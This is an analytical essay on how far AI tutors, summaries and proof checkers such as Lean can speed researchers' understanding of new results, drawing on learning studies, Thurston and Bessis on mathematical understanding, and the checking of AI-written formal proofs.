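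The design of the tutor seems to matter a lot. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems than students with no AI, but scored 17% lower in a later exam taken without AI. Another group used a version that gave hints prepared with teachers instead of answers. They did much better in practice than students with no AI, and about as well in the exam.

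Trained professionals can lose understanding in the same way. Heidari and Mohseni cited Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) as a warning about lost expertise. In that experiment, 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, completed tasks with an unfamiliar library. The half with an AI assistant averaged 50% in a quiz afterwards, against 67% for the half without one, and did not finish significantly faster. The assistant would write the code if asked, and many participants let it, but those who used it mainly to ask about concepts did well in the quiz. This is some evidence that AI helps experts when they use it for explanations but reduces their understanding when they have it do the work.

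Very few studies have tested how researchers or other experts absorb difficult new ideas. *Augmenting Scientific Papers with Just-in-Time, Position-Sensitive Definitions of Terms and Symbols* (Head and colleagues, 2021) describes a reading tool that shows what a symbol means when the reader clicks on it. In a small study, researchers answered questions about a paper's notation faster with the tool. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2025), Schut and colleagues used example positions to teach four grandmasters ideas that the chess program AlphaZero appeared to use. All four then chose better moves in new positions. With four participants and no comparison group, the study proves little, but it is unusual in showing top experts learning something from a machine that they had not learned from other people.

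Results for students may not carry over to researchers. A researcher knows better what to ask, so a tutor might save her more time than it saves a student. But *The Expertise Reversal Effect* (Kalyuga and colleagues, 2003) describes how detailed guidance that helps beginners can slow down people who already know the subject, because they have to read explanations they don't need.

### Summaries

Unlike a tutor, a summary saves time by giving people less to read. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun (2025) tested how this affects learning in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search on Depth of Learning*, a series of experiments with more than 10,000 participants. Participants used either an AI summary or ordinary web search to learn about an everyday topic, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, and then wrote advice for someone else.

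People who had used AI spent less time on the task and felt they had learned less deeply. The advice they wrote was shorter, contained fewer facts and was more like other participants' advice. Readers who didn't know where the advice came from were less willing to follow it. The gap remained in an experiment where both groups saw the same facts, one in a single summary and the other across several web pages. Melumad and Yun concluded that people learn more deeply when they have to find and combine the information themselves.

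In the table's terms, the summary had removed some of the working through along with the reading. The same change may therefore have reduced both time and depth. But gardening advice is far from research, and the experiments measured understanding only indirectly, through how people felt about their knowledge and how well they could advise others. A researcher who reads a summary to choose papers loses nothing if she then works through the ones she chose.

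AI summaries can also overgeneralise a paper's findings. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 AI summaries with the original scientific texts. They looked for conclusions broader than the original, such as "the drug is effective" in place of "the drug was effective in the patients studied". AI summaries of medical articles were almost five times as likely as expert-written ones to contain such conclusions. The worst of the ten models overgeneralised in up to 73% of cases, and most models continued to overgeneralise when the researchers asked for accuracy.

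The models in that test date from early 2025 or before, and later ones may be more careful. This kind of error still does the most damage to a reader who wants to understand a result, because understanding includes knowing where the result fails. In mathematics, leaving out a condition can make a theorem false. Every continuous function on a closed interval reaches a maximum, but a continuous function on an open interval may not. Someone who reads a summary without the word "closed" saves no time if she builds on it and then has to redo the work. If she checks every summary against the paper to prevent this, she spends much of the time the summary was meant to save.

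### Whether AI prose is easier to read

Readers would also save time if AI wrote more readable sentences than scientists do. In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (October 2026), Cekini, Biondi and colleagues compared 496 news articles with versions rewritten by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, which they had told to keep all the facts but use its own words. They trained a program on recordings of people's eye movements to predict how long a reader would spend on each word, but they did not time anyone reading the articles.

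The predicted reading time was 115.6 seconds for an average AI version and 117.1 seconds for the original, a saving of about 1%. The AI versions had about 3% fewer words, but the predicted time per word was 1.6% higher because the model used longer and rarer words. The more the model shortened an article, the more the time per word tended to rise. So cutting words may save less reading time than the drop in word count suggests.

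These differences are too small to be strong evidence. The program's predictions for a text are typically wrong by about 15 milliseconds a word, while its predictions for the AI and human versions differed by only 3.5. Random errors mostly cancel out over 496 pairs of articles, but a consistent bias in its predictions for AI prose would not. Cekini and colleagues also asked for a news article with the same content, not an easier one, so the comparison concerns the prose a model writes by default. A model might do much better when asked to explain.

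Scientific papers with signs of AI use look harder to read. Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025), in *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, studied the abstracts of 17 million papers published between 2000 and 2024. To estimate how likely an abstract was to involve AI, they counted how often it used any of 300 words that AI models overuse, such as "delve" and "meticulous". They measured readability with the Flesch Reading Ease score, which is based on the average number of syllables per word and words per sentence. A higher score means an easier text.

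In computer science, mathematics, medicine and physics, the quarter of papers with the most AI words scored about 25% to 50% lower than the quarter with the fewest. The gap was large in medicine (0.76 standard deviations) and small in mathematics (0.16).

AI may not be the cause of this correlation. Readability had been declining for more than two decades before ChatGPT, though it fell faster from 2023. Authors who find writing in English difficult may be more likely to use AI, and their papers might have scored low without it. The method also creates part of the gap, because many of the AI words are long and the Flesch score penalises long words. In a 150-word abstract, replacing three two-syllable words with four-syllable ones lowers the score by 3.4 points. The score also doesn't measure the quality of the explanation, so a proof written in short words would score well even with half its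 steps missing.

In the same comparison, papers with the most AI words had about 30% more promotional words, such as "novel" and "groundbreaking". This could matter more than syllable counts to a busy researcher, who relies on abstracts to decide what to read. If every abstract describes a breakthrough, finding the right paper takes longer.

Easier sentences can reduce only the time spent decoding, which is 10 of the 50 hours in the table. Even if readers decoded the prose instantly, they would be only 1.25 times as fast.

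### Why a clear text can leave readers overconfident

Someone who finishes a well-written explanation may wrongly believe she understands the result. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil studied this kind of mistake in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002) by asking people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets, and then to write out step by step how each one works. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the devices. Rozenblit and Keil named the mistake the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for facts, such as the capitals of countries, and for the plots of films.

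"The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science" suggests that people confuse what they can see with what they know. Someone looking at a lock can see its parts and work out some of what they do, so she feels she could explain all of it from memory. She rarely has to explain a lock to anyone, so she rarely discovers that she can't. She can more easily tell whether she knows a fact, such as a country's capital, because she either remembers it or doesn't.

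Each step of a written explanation may seem obvious as the reader follows it, yet she may be unable to reproduce the argument after closing the document, or to tell what would happen if one assumption changed. Readers usually notice what they have missed when they get stuck, and they get stuck less often when the text is smooth.

*Measuring Actual Learning Versus Feeling of Learning in Response to Being Actively Engaged in the Classroom* (Deslauriers et al., 2019) compared polished physics lectures at Harvard with classes in which students had to work on the problems themselves. The students learned more from the active classes but felt they had learned more from the lectures. They apparently took their struggle with the problems as a sign that they were learning badly.

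Superficial features of a chatbot, such as its response time, also affect how people rate its answers. In an experiment at New York University, 240 people used the same chatbot with replies delayed by two, nine or twenty seconds, and those who waited longer thought the answers were more carefully considered (ScienceBlog, 2026). The experiment measured people's opinion of the answers, not of their own understanding, so it only weakly supports the idea that readers misjudge AI explanations.

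If readers overrate what they have understood, they will stop too early, and some of the time they appear to save will come from leaving work undone. Researchers' reports that AI saves them time deserve some caution for the same reason. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on their own projects with and without early-2025 AI tools. The programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. Newer tools may well speed programmers up, but that would not make people's estimates of the time they save more reliable.

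### Explanations fitted to one reader

The case against large savings rests mostly on texts that are the same for every reader, whereas an AI tutor can adapt to each person. Suppose a proof uses three theories, each of which takes 6 hours to learn, and a mathematician already knows two of them. A paper written for everyone has to cover all three or assume all three. A tutor can ask her what she knows and teach her only the missing one, which takes 6 hours instead of 18. It can also ask her to explain a step back in her own words, which is how Rozenblit and Keil's participants noticed the gaps in their understanding.

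Mathematicians already use AI this way. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, asks models to explain unfamiliar mathematics, and has finally started on subjects he had noted as interesting but put aside for years. When he has a promising argument, he asks two or three other models to find what is wrong with it, then reads it critically himself. He does not take their agreement as proof, partly because models share errors, but he finds that their objections often save him time. So interactive help can also shorten some of the checking, which a better text could do little to reduce.

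Freedman (2026), in *Mathematicians*, recommends learning everything AI systems can teach about a problem and its context, and pushing them until they are stuck. He also proposes a shared workspace in which mathematicians tell AI systems about their new ideas. The systems would pass an idea on to another mathematician when it could help with her work. If this worked, it would reduce the time spent on two more parts of absorption, because she would not have to search for the idea and would get it when she could connect it with her own problem.

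Once a tutor helps with every part of the work, *f* is no longer 0.6. If the tutor affected 45 of the 50 hours, the limit would rise from 2.5 to 10. dynomight gives a more general reason to expect large gains. If batteries became a hundred times cheaper, people would use them in new ways and eventually rebuild the energy system around them. Similarly, a mathematician who only automates a few steps of her old routine has not found out how fast she could go. On this view, a calculation based on how researchers divide their time today underestimates the possible gain, because they will reorganise their work around what AI does well. This is a strong objection to any particular value of *f*. There is still a limit, because the reader always has to do some of the work, but that part might turn out to be small.

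One way to reorganise the work is to have people take part in the research instead of reading about it afterwards. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), a position paper, argues that people and AI systems doing research together would progress faster than people alone and more transparently than AI alone. The paper offers no measurements, but the claim about transparency is plausible for those who take part. Contaldi, who directed an AI agent through his study of arXiv, presumably understood the analysis far better than someone who first saw it in the finished paper, but everyone else still had to read that paper.

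There are also reasons to think that readers will still need much of the time they spend now. Alberto (2026), in *Millennium Pastimes*, attributes to Terence Tao the view that struggling with a problem changes the mathematician, and that a proof loses much of its value without the struggle. Alberto adds that experts would rather develop one proof fully than learn ten after the fact. That may be too sweeping, since nobody can develop every proof they need. But if effort produces some of the understanding, a tutor that removes the effort also removes that understanding, as apparently happened to the Turkish students who used the ordinary chatbot. A good tutor would have to reduce the time readers waste on confusing notation while still letting them struggle with the idea.

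Some results may also be hard to explain. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* warns that AI systems may come to express discoveries in concepts that don't correspond to human ones. It compares these systems with chess engines, whose best moves even grandmasters cannot always understand. A tutor would then have to teach the new concepts before explaining the result, which could take the reader longer than learning ordinary prerequisites. But chess also gives some grounds for optimism. Today's top players study engine lines extensively and are stronger than any earlier generation, and they have learned a great deal from moves they only partly understand.

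Freedman reports that AI has made mathematicians study harder than they have since school. Better explanations may therefore lead researchers to learn more without spending less time studying, as Idrissi did when he returned to his old notes. They would still absorb more, but they would have no extra time for the growing number of other papers.

How long a gain in reading speed would help depends on how quickly output grows. If the number of mathematics papers kept growing at the 44% a year that Contaldi found for 2026, mathematicians who read 2.5 times as fast for the same number of hours could keep up for about two and a half years before the share of papers they absorbed fell below its original level. A tenfold gain would last a little over six years. At the 9% a year by which arXiv grew for three decades, even the 2.5-fold gain would have lasted more than ten years.

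## What understanding a result adds to knowing that it is true

People who accept a result without understanding it lose whatever understanding adds to knowing that it is true. A theorem about square numbers shows the difference.

### What it means to understand why something is true

The numbers 5 and 13 are both sums of two squares, because 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2². Their product is one too, because 65 = 7² + 4². The logician Jeremy Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, gives two proofs that this works for every such pair. One multiplies everything out with school algebra and rearranges it:

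(*a*² + *b*²)(*c*² + *d*²) = (*ac* − *bd*)² + (*ad* + *bc*)².

Anyone can check this, but it looks like a lucky accident. The other proof uses Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is a square root of −1. The norm of a Gaussian integer is *a*² + *b*², and the norm of a product is the product of the norms. If two numbers are sums of two squares, both are norms, so their product is also a norm and therefore a sum of two squares.

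Both proofs show that the theorem is true, but a reader who understands the second can also use it to judge similar claims. If she replaces *i* with the square root of −2, the same argument shows that the product of two numbers of the form *a*² + 2*b*² also has that form. She might also suspect that the theorem fails for sums of three squares, because the argument would need a number system with three parts whose norms multiply. It does fail, since 3 and 5 are sums of three squares (if 0 counts as a square) but their product, 15, is not.

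In *Understanding Why* (2015), the philosopher Alison Hills defines understanding through abilities like these. Suppose *q* is the reason *p* is true. A person understands why *p* is true if she correctly judges that *p* is true because of *q*, and can normally do six things. The table applies these six abilities to the theorem, where *q* is the fact that norms multiply.

| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
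| Follow someone else's explanation of *p* | Follow the proof with Gaussian integers |
| Explain *p* in her own words | Tell a colleague why the theorem holds |
| Conclude *p* from *q* | Derive the theorem after hearing that norms multiply |
| Draw the matching conclusion in a similar case | Derive the version for *a*² + 2*b*² |
| Given *p*, give *q* as the reason | Name the property of norms when asked why the theorem holds |
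| Give the right reason in a similar case | On hearing that the theorem also holds for four squares, look for a number system with four parts |

A person can have some of these abilities and lack others, or be better at some than at others, so understanding comes in degrees.

On this definition, someone can know that a result is true, and even know the reason, without understanding it. Suppose an electrician tells a child that faulty wiring caused a house fire. The child knows why the house burned down, but if he doesn't know how wiring could start a fire, he can't tell whether a loose plug might start one too. Checking a proof can leave a mathematician in a similar position. Avigad quotes Henri Poincaré's remark that most people want to know whether each step of a proof is correct and also why the steps come in the order they do.

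People can be familiar with something without understanding it. Everybody is familiar with the blue of the sky, but few people can explain it. This counts against a theory Lipton considers in *What Good Is an Explanation?*, that explanations help people understand things by making them familiar. The feeling of having understood is also an unreliable guide, as Rozenblit and Keil's experiment with locks and zips showed. Hills's abilities are easier to test, because a reader can try the theorem on a new case and check whether she gets it right.

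### Thurston and Bessis on what mathematicians produce

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston, a leading geometer, argued that what mathematicians produce is human understanding. He pointed to the four-colour theorem, that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a massive computer calculation. Their proof was controversial, but Thurston thought this had little to do with doubts about the theorem. He thought mathematicians wanted a proof they could understand, as well as the knowledge that the theorem was true. He also compared the habit of counting theorems to a mistake beginners make with computers, when they print out the first 10,000 primes and then find they didn't really want the list.

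Thurston's own career gave him better evidence. As a young man he quickly proved dramatic theorems about foliations (ways of dividing a space into layers). His papers were terse and assumed a lot of background. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of the subject because Thurston was "cleaning it out", although he believed that many approachable questions remained. In his next subject, the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, he concentrated on explaining how he thought. He mailed notes to about 1,200 people and was slow to publish some of the theorems he could prove. This time, many others joined in and the field thrived.

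The comparison is useful because Thurston worked in both fields, but he changed two things at once. He explained more, and he left more theorems for others to prove and get credit for. He thought both changes mattered. An AI system that solved most of a field's open problems in papers few people could follow would repeat both of his early mistakes, and might drive people out of the field in the same way.

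Not all mathematicians share Thurston's view. His essay was a reply to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised speculative mathematics and used his work as an example. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that people who quote the essay often forget he was defending himself. In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn warned that a mathematician of such extraordinary power should be careful about generalising from his own experience. *As Thurston Says*, by Hanna and Larvor, contrasts the essay with the very different accounts that equally distinguished mathematicians give of their practice. Thurston acknowledged that people sometimes want a theorem only to quote it. Others soon began quoting his main theorem about three-dimensional spaces, partly because they trusted him and the experts who had talked through the proof with him.

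David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, applies Thurston's argument to AI in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026). He recalls that one of his best theorems was easy to state and prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and inventing the concepts that made it easy to express. In his view, mathematicians could reward people for theorems because solving a famous problem almost always required a new concept. AI systems can now solve problems without producing concepts that anyone else can use.

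Bessis's main example is a proof about the densest way to pack spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions, for which Maryna Viazovska won a Fields Medal. A startup called Math Inc used AI to turn it into about 200,000 lines of Lean, a language for machine-checkable proofs. The volunteers who maintain Mathlib, the main shared library of Lean mathematics, objected because the code lacked the general definitions that would let other people build on it. Math Inc had also taken the credit for finishing first, which left little reward for anyone who cleaned up the code. Bessis expects mathematics to split into one library that people understand and another of results that are certainly correct but that nobody has understood. He accepts that the second could still have significant value.

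Idrissi mostly agrees with Bessis but puts more weight on knowing that a statement is true, which he says can matter enormously whether or not the proof is illuminating. If an AI system settled a question that had bothered him for years, he would be very interested, but he would consider the work unfinished until he understood the answer. Idrissi's position is easier to defend because it allows for people who need only the answer.

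### An oracle that gives no reasons

An oracle that correctly labeled any mathematical statement true or false, without giving reasons, would help mathematicians a great deal. They could build on every true conjecture and stop trying to prove false ones. An engineer could check whether a design meets its specification before building it.

They could also use it to do some of the work that seems to require understanding. If a theorem has five conditions, a mathematician can learn which ones it needs by asking about all 31 versions that leave out one or more. If a conjecture is false and its smallest counterexample is below a million, she can find that number by halving the range about twenty times.

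She could even obtain a proof, if one exists. She first asks whether there is a proof of at most a million characters whose first character is in the first half of the alphabet. She keeps halving the possibilities until she has found that character, then does the same for each later one. With 256 possible characters, each takes eight questions, so a proof of a million characters takes about eight million, which a computer could ask.

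But the resulting proof might be as hard to follow as the algebraic one above, and far longer. The oracle could label only statements she had already written down, so it could confirm that the theorem on sums of two squares also holds for *a*² + 2*b*² only if she thought to ask. She would still have to invent the concepts in which a theorem becomes easy to express, which Bessis calls the hard part. She could test as many guesses as she liked, but without knowing why each was true or false, she would have little to guide the next one.

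### Aspirin before anyone knew how it worked

Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but nobody knew how it worked until 1971, when John Vane showed that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain, fever and inflammation. For about seventy years, doctors and patients used aspirin successfully without knowing this. They knew what it was good for, worked out doses by trial and error, and learned that it could irritate the stomach.

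Doctors could even find new uses for aspirin without knowing how it worked. Around 1950 Lawrence Craven, a doctor in California, noticed that patients who chewed aspirin gum after having their tonsils removed tended to bleed more. He guessed that aspirin might prevent the blood clots that cause heart attacks, and began giving it to his patients. He was right, but he had no control group and couldn't explain how aspirin worked, and few doctors took notice.

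Once researchers knew how aspirin works, they could explain facts that had seemed unrelated. Prostaglandins protect the stomach lining, so aspirin can damage it by blocking them. Aspirin also permanently disables the enzyme that platelets, the cells that start a clot, use to make a clotting signal. Platelets cannot replace the enzyme, so a small daily dose is enough to prevent clots. Lipton asked what an explanation is good for. Here, it helped doctors understand why the same pill had such different effects and decide how much of it to give.

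But partial understanding can also mislead. In the 1990s drug companies designed painkillers to block one form of the enzyme and spare the form that protects the stomach. The reasoning was sound but incomplete, and Merck withdrew one of these drugs, Vioxx, in 2004 after a trial showed that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The companies needed trials to learn whether the drugs were safe, just as Craven had needed one to show that aspirin prevented heart attacks.

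People who use an unexplained result can do whatever they can test directly. They do worse when they have to decide what to test next or act in a new situation where no one has tested the result.

### What people need understanding for

The psychologist Tania Lombrozo suggests in Edge's *Learning By Thinking* that people explain past events because doing so helps them predict and intervene later. The abilities Hills describes have more specific uses. Someone who can draw the right conclusion in a similar case can extend a result. Someone who knows the reason for a result can notice when that reason no longer applies and look for another way to get the same result. Understanding also seems to help people judge whether a question was the right one and choose what to aim for.

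One objection is that none of this requires human understanding, since anyone can ask an AI system to do the work. Unlike the oracle, an AI system gives reasons and accepts open-ended requests. Avigad argues that a theory of understanding can describe the abilities involved without specifying whether people or machines have them. If he is right, AI systems may be able to understand results on behalf of the people who use them. The objection is stronger for some uses of a result than for others. The network engineer, for example, has a proof that no message ever gets stuck under her routing method.

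**Extending the result.** Suppose the engineer wants the same guarantee for a network with wireless links. She can ask an AI system to prove it, or to suggest other extensions she hasn't thought of. AI can take over this use of understanding most easily. If a proof checker accepts the new proof, she may not need to know why it works.

Someone who understands a proof can notice when its assumptions stop holding. Suppose a proof about a company's network assumes that switches never restart, and the company buys switches that restart every night. An employee who understands the proof will see the problem when she reads the order form, which she would otherwise have no reason to question. She could also ask an AI system once to watch for such changes all the time. But the system would miss any change it had no data on, and if it had overlooked an assumption when it wrote the proof, it might overlook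 the same one when monitoring the network.

**Repairing it.** An AI system can also propose a new method for switches that restart. People lose little by leaving the repair to AI when they can easily check it, but when they can't, it helps if somebody understands the original. Bessis observes that published mathematics is full of mistakes, but most are easy to contain and fix because the authors understood what they were doing and the main idea was right. Thurston similarly thought that people are poor at checking formal correctness but good at spotting possible weaknesses in an argument.

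**Judging whether the question was the right one.** The guarantee that messages never get stuck allows a message to take six hours to arrive, so it may be true but of no use to the engineer's customers. An AI system could point this out if it knew what her customers wanted. In research, though, people often disagree about what they want. In Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates imagines an AI system that proves that the square of any number divisible by two is divisible by four, then that the square of any number divisible by three is divisible by nine, and so on. Every proof is correct, but only the first is worth reading. A good AI system would notice that the proofs all use the same idea, and it could probably learn to predict which results experts will find important. But those predictions rest on the judgement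 of people who understand the field, and they would be harder to correct if such people became rare.

**Choosing aims.** The engineer has to decide whether speed matters more than reliability. She can ask an AI system what she would give up with each choice and which it recommends. If she lets the system make the decision as well as do the work, she would still need some idea of what she wanted in order to judge whether that was wise.

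So AI can quite easily take over extension and repair where somebody can check the results, but judging questions and choosing aims are harder to hand over. Judging and choosing also take less reading than one might expect. The engineer has to understand what the theorem states to see that "never stuck" doesn't mean "fast", but she can ignore the proof. A patient can choose between two treatments by learning what each is likely to do to her, without knowing how either works. For many decisions, then, people need to spend an hour or two on a result rather than the 50 hours in the earlier example. Research mathematicians are an exception, because they choose problems partly for the methods a solution might bring, and they can't judge those methods without studying proofs.

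The objection also doesn't apply to people who want understanding for its own sake. Grimm (2009), in *Understanding*, reports that many philosophers of science consider the aim of scientific inquiry to be understanding, beyond just acquiring true beliefs. An AI system can't understand the answer for Idrissi, just as it can't enjoy a concert for him. This doesn't settle how much society should pay for such understanding, and Idrissi himself says that his tastes are not a formula for distributing research budgets.

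### Whether one person can pass understanding on to another

An expert who understands a result may be able to save everyone else the trouble by telling them about it, but philosophers disagree about whether understanding can be passed on this way. Hills thinks that testimony, which asks listeners to accept something on the speaker's word, doesn't normally pass on understanding. The electrician can tell the child in one sentence what caused the fire, but that won't give him the ability to judge other cases. Others reply that understanding is only a richer kind of knowledge, about causes and how they are connected, so a speaker can pass it on piece by piece. The electrician could have gone on to tell the child how wiring overheats.

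The two sides agree more than they seem to, because how much listeners gain from being told something depends on what they can already do. An apprentice electrician would understand the fire as soon as he heard "faulty wiring". Thurston noticed the same thing among mathematicians. A specialist can often explain a new theorem to a colleague in the same subfield within minutes, while reading the paper would take the colleague hours or days. At a workshop in 1980, he could explain some parts of his proof to topologists in two minutes, but analysts needed an hour's lecture to begin understanding them. For other parts the reverse was true, and some parts nobody there could have grasped within an hour.

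The answer greatly affects how many expert hours a field needs. Suppose that eleven people need to understand each result, and that the field has 1,000 reading hours a year, as before. If one of them spends 50 hours on a result and then explains it to the other ten in an hour, the total is 61 hours, and the field can absorb 16 results a year. If each of the eleven has to work through it alone, the total is 550 hours, and the field can absorb fewer than two. Thurston's experience suggests that the lower total is realistic only within a subfield, and only for listeners who can ask questions. He thought most of the audience at an average mathematics talk gets little out of it.

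### Whether a group can understand what no member does

Some results may be too long for any one person to understand. The usual example is the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. About a hundred mathematicians proved it in several hundred papers, and very few people have ever known the whole proof well. If understanding consists of abilities, there is a good case that these mathematicians understood it collectively. Someone with a question about one part could find a colleague to explain it, and together they could extend and repair the theorem. Avigad accepts that it makes sense to speak of a research community's collective understanding of a concept, and Thurston thought mathematical understanding lay partly in the "social fabric" of a community.

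The same proof also shows why others are sceptical. In 1983 Daniel Gorenstein, who had led the effort, announced that it was complete. But one large case was unfinished, and Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith did not publish the missing part, which ran to well over a thousand pages, until 2004. Specialists can each understand their own part while nobody sees clearly whether the parts fit together or whether one is missing. Mathematicians did find and fill the gap, so it doesn't rule out understanding by a group, but it suggests that a group needs some members who spend their time on how the parts connect.

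If groups can understand results in this way, very long proofs become much more manageable. Suppose one person would need 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, to understand a proof. In the earlier breakdown, 36% of the time went on learning prerequisites. Ten specialists who each read the tenth of the proof closest to their own field might save most of that, so their reading would take about 1,280 hours in total. If each spent another 20 hours working out with the others how the parts fit together, the total would be 1,480 hours, and they could finish in about a month. If each had to understand the whole proof, the total could reach 20,000 hours.

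An AI system might also be a member of the group. One person could then study a single part in about 130 hours and leave the other nine to the system. Avigad's account seems to allow this, because it treats an ability the same way whether a person or a machine has it. But if the system misunderstood one of its nine parts, nobody else in the group would know enough to notice, so this saves time only for people who are willing to trust the system.

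## Checking a proof that nobody yet understands

Some proofs are too long even for a group of specialists to read. A computer can still check whether such a proof is correct, and mathematicians have argued since the 1970s about whether that is enough.

### The four-colour theorem

The debate began with Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem in 1976. They supposed that some maps need five colours, and showed that the smallest such map would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 small arrangements of countries. But if a map that needs five colours contains one of these arrangements, some smaller map also needs five, so the smallest one cannot exist. A computer took more than a thousand hours in total to confirm this for all the arrangements, and nobody could have repeated the work by hand.

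In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko asked whether the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem was a proof at all. Mathematicians expected to be able to survey a proof, that is, to go through it from start to finish and see that it works, but nobody could survey this one. People believed the computer's part because they had evidence that the machine worked properly, much as they might believe the result of an experiment. Tymoczko concluded that anyone who accepts the theorem must also accept a new kind of proof that rests partly on experience.

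People make mistakes in long proofs too, so relying on a computer isn't obviously worse. But Appel and Haken had written their programs for this one problem, and nobody had tested them on anything else. Georges Gonthier largely removed this worry in 2005, when he announced a version of the whole proof, including the computer's part, for a general proof checker called Coq. People still couldn't survey the proof, but they could now trust it for the same reasons they trusted other proofs Coq had checked.

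### How a proof checker works

Lean treats each mathematical statement as a type, which is a label for a kind of object, and each proof of the statement as an object of that type. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, so a mathematician who also has a proof of A can give it to the function and get a proof of B. To check this step, a program only has to confirm that the function accepts that type of object, much as a spreadsheet can reject a name in a column of dates. A long proof is one very large expression made of such steps.

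People and AI systems rarely write these expressions by hand. They write shorter instructions, such as "simplify both sides", which Lean expands into the full expressions. Mistakes in the expansion do no harm, because a small program called the kernel checks the finished expression in the same way no matter who wrote the proof. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) points out that this suits AI systems, which are good at proposing plausible proofs but often get them wrong. They can propose any number of proofs, and the kernel will reject the incorrect ones.

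Every proof starts from axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. Most mathematics in Lean uses three. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, another allows choosing a member from any nonempty collection, and the third is a technical rule for treating equivalent objects as the same. An author could cheat by adding the theorem itself as a fourth axiom, or by leaving a difficult step marked as unfinished. Lean has a command that lists every assumption behind a theorem, and both tricks show up in the list.

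The kernel might have a bug, so people can export the full expression to a file and run other checkers on it. Different programmers wrote these checkers in different languages, and, as Hindustan Times explains, a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

### What people still have to read

A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement is the one people had in mind. In Lean, for example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. Suppose someone asks an AI system whether (*a* − *b*) + *b* always equals *a*, and the system writes the question in terms of natural numbers. It can then disprove the formal version with *a* = 3 and *b* = 5, because 0 + 5 is 5. Lean will accept the proof because it is valid, even though the person was asking about ordinary subtraction.

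Statement fidelity is whether the formal statement means what people take it to mean. To check it, a person has to read the statement and every definition it depends on, but can skip the proof. In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) measured the Lean files for the ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026. The proofs took up 20.6 megabytes. The statements, which people had to read, took up 55.6 kilobytes, or about 1/379 as much.

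But those few pages were hard to read. The statement files contained their own 218 definitions, including some for standard concepts that experts had already defined in the shared library Mathlib. A reader had to compare each new definition with the usual one. OpenAI's records listed the files as reviewed by AI agents.

One of the ten results was a claimed counterexample to a conjecture by Alain Connes about when an algebra built from a group determines the group. Its formal statement had 223 lines. Within a day, a critique claimed that the groups failed one of the conjecture's conditions. Other people found an apparent mistake in the critique, which itself looked machine-generated, and some asked language models which side was right. Four weeks later, as far as Kallel and El Louadi could tell, no specialist had publicly read the 223 lines and explained what they meant.

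Kallel and El Louadi take no position on whether the counterexample is correct. They point out that the formal statement includes the disputed condition, with its standard definition. The dispute is whether the argument for that condition, which deals with one class of groups, applies to the groups actually constructed, and nobody can settle this by reading the statement alone. Kallel and El Louadi add that another definition may cover fewer cases than the usual one, and that only an expert can judge whether this matters.

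Even careful people can get a statement slightly wrong. Kallel and El Louadi describe an example from Thomas Hales's work on the densest way to pack equal spheres. Hales showed that the density of a packing inside a ball of radius *r* is at most π/√18 + *c*/*r*, where the constant *c* could depend on the packing. The theorem needed the stronger claim that a single *c* works for all packings.

Kallel and El Louadi argue that no program can check fidelity, even in principle. To compare a formal statement with an informal question, a program would need a formal version of the question, and somebody would then have to judge whether that version was right. The philosopher James Fetzer made a similar argument about computer programs in 1988. Their argument shows that the last step has to be an informal judgement, but not that a person has to make it. An AI system can also read a conjecture and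 compare it with a definition. But anyone who accepts its answer is trusting the system, and proof checkers were supposed to make that unnecessary.

*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a more thorough audit. AI agents wrote all the Lean code for a theorem in quantum computing. The team and an author of the original paper then traced the main statement through every definition it used, down to Lean's most basic concepts, to check that the agents had not weakened the conclusion or added an assumption.

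### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that, apart from well-understood exceptions, the zeta function is zero only at points whose real part is one half. A week earlier, forecasters on the website Metaculus had expected a proof in about 2035, according to thezvi, and Tao had recently suggested 2050.

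Alpöge published a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files instead of a paper (HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026)). Reading the code once at ten seconds a line would take about 48,000 hours, or 24 years of full-time work.

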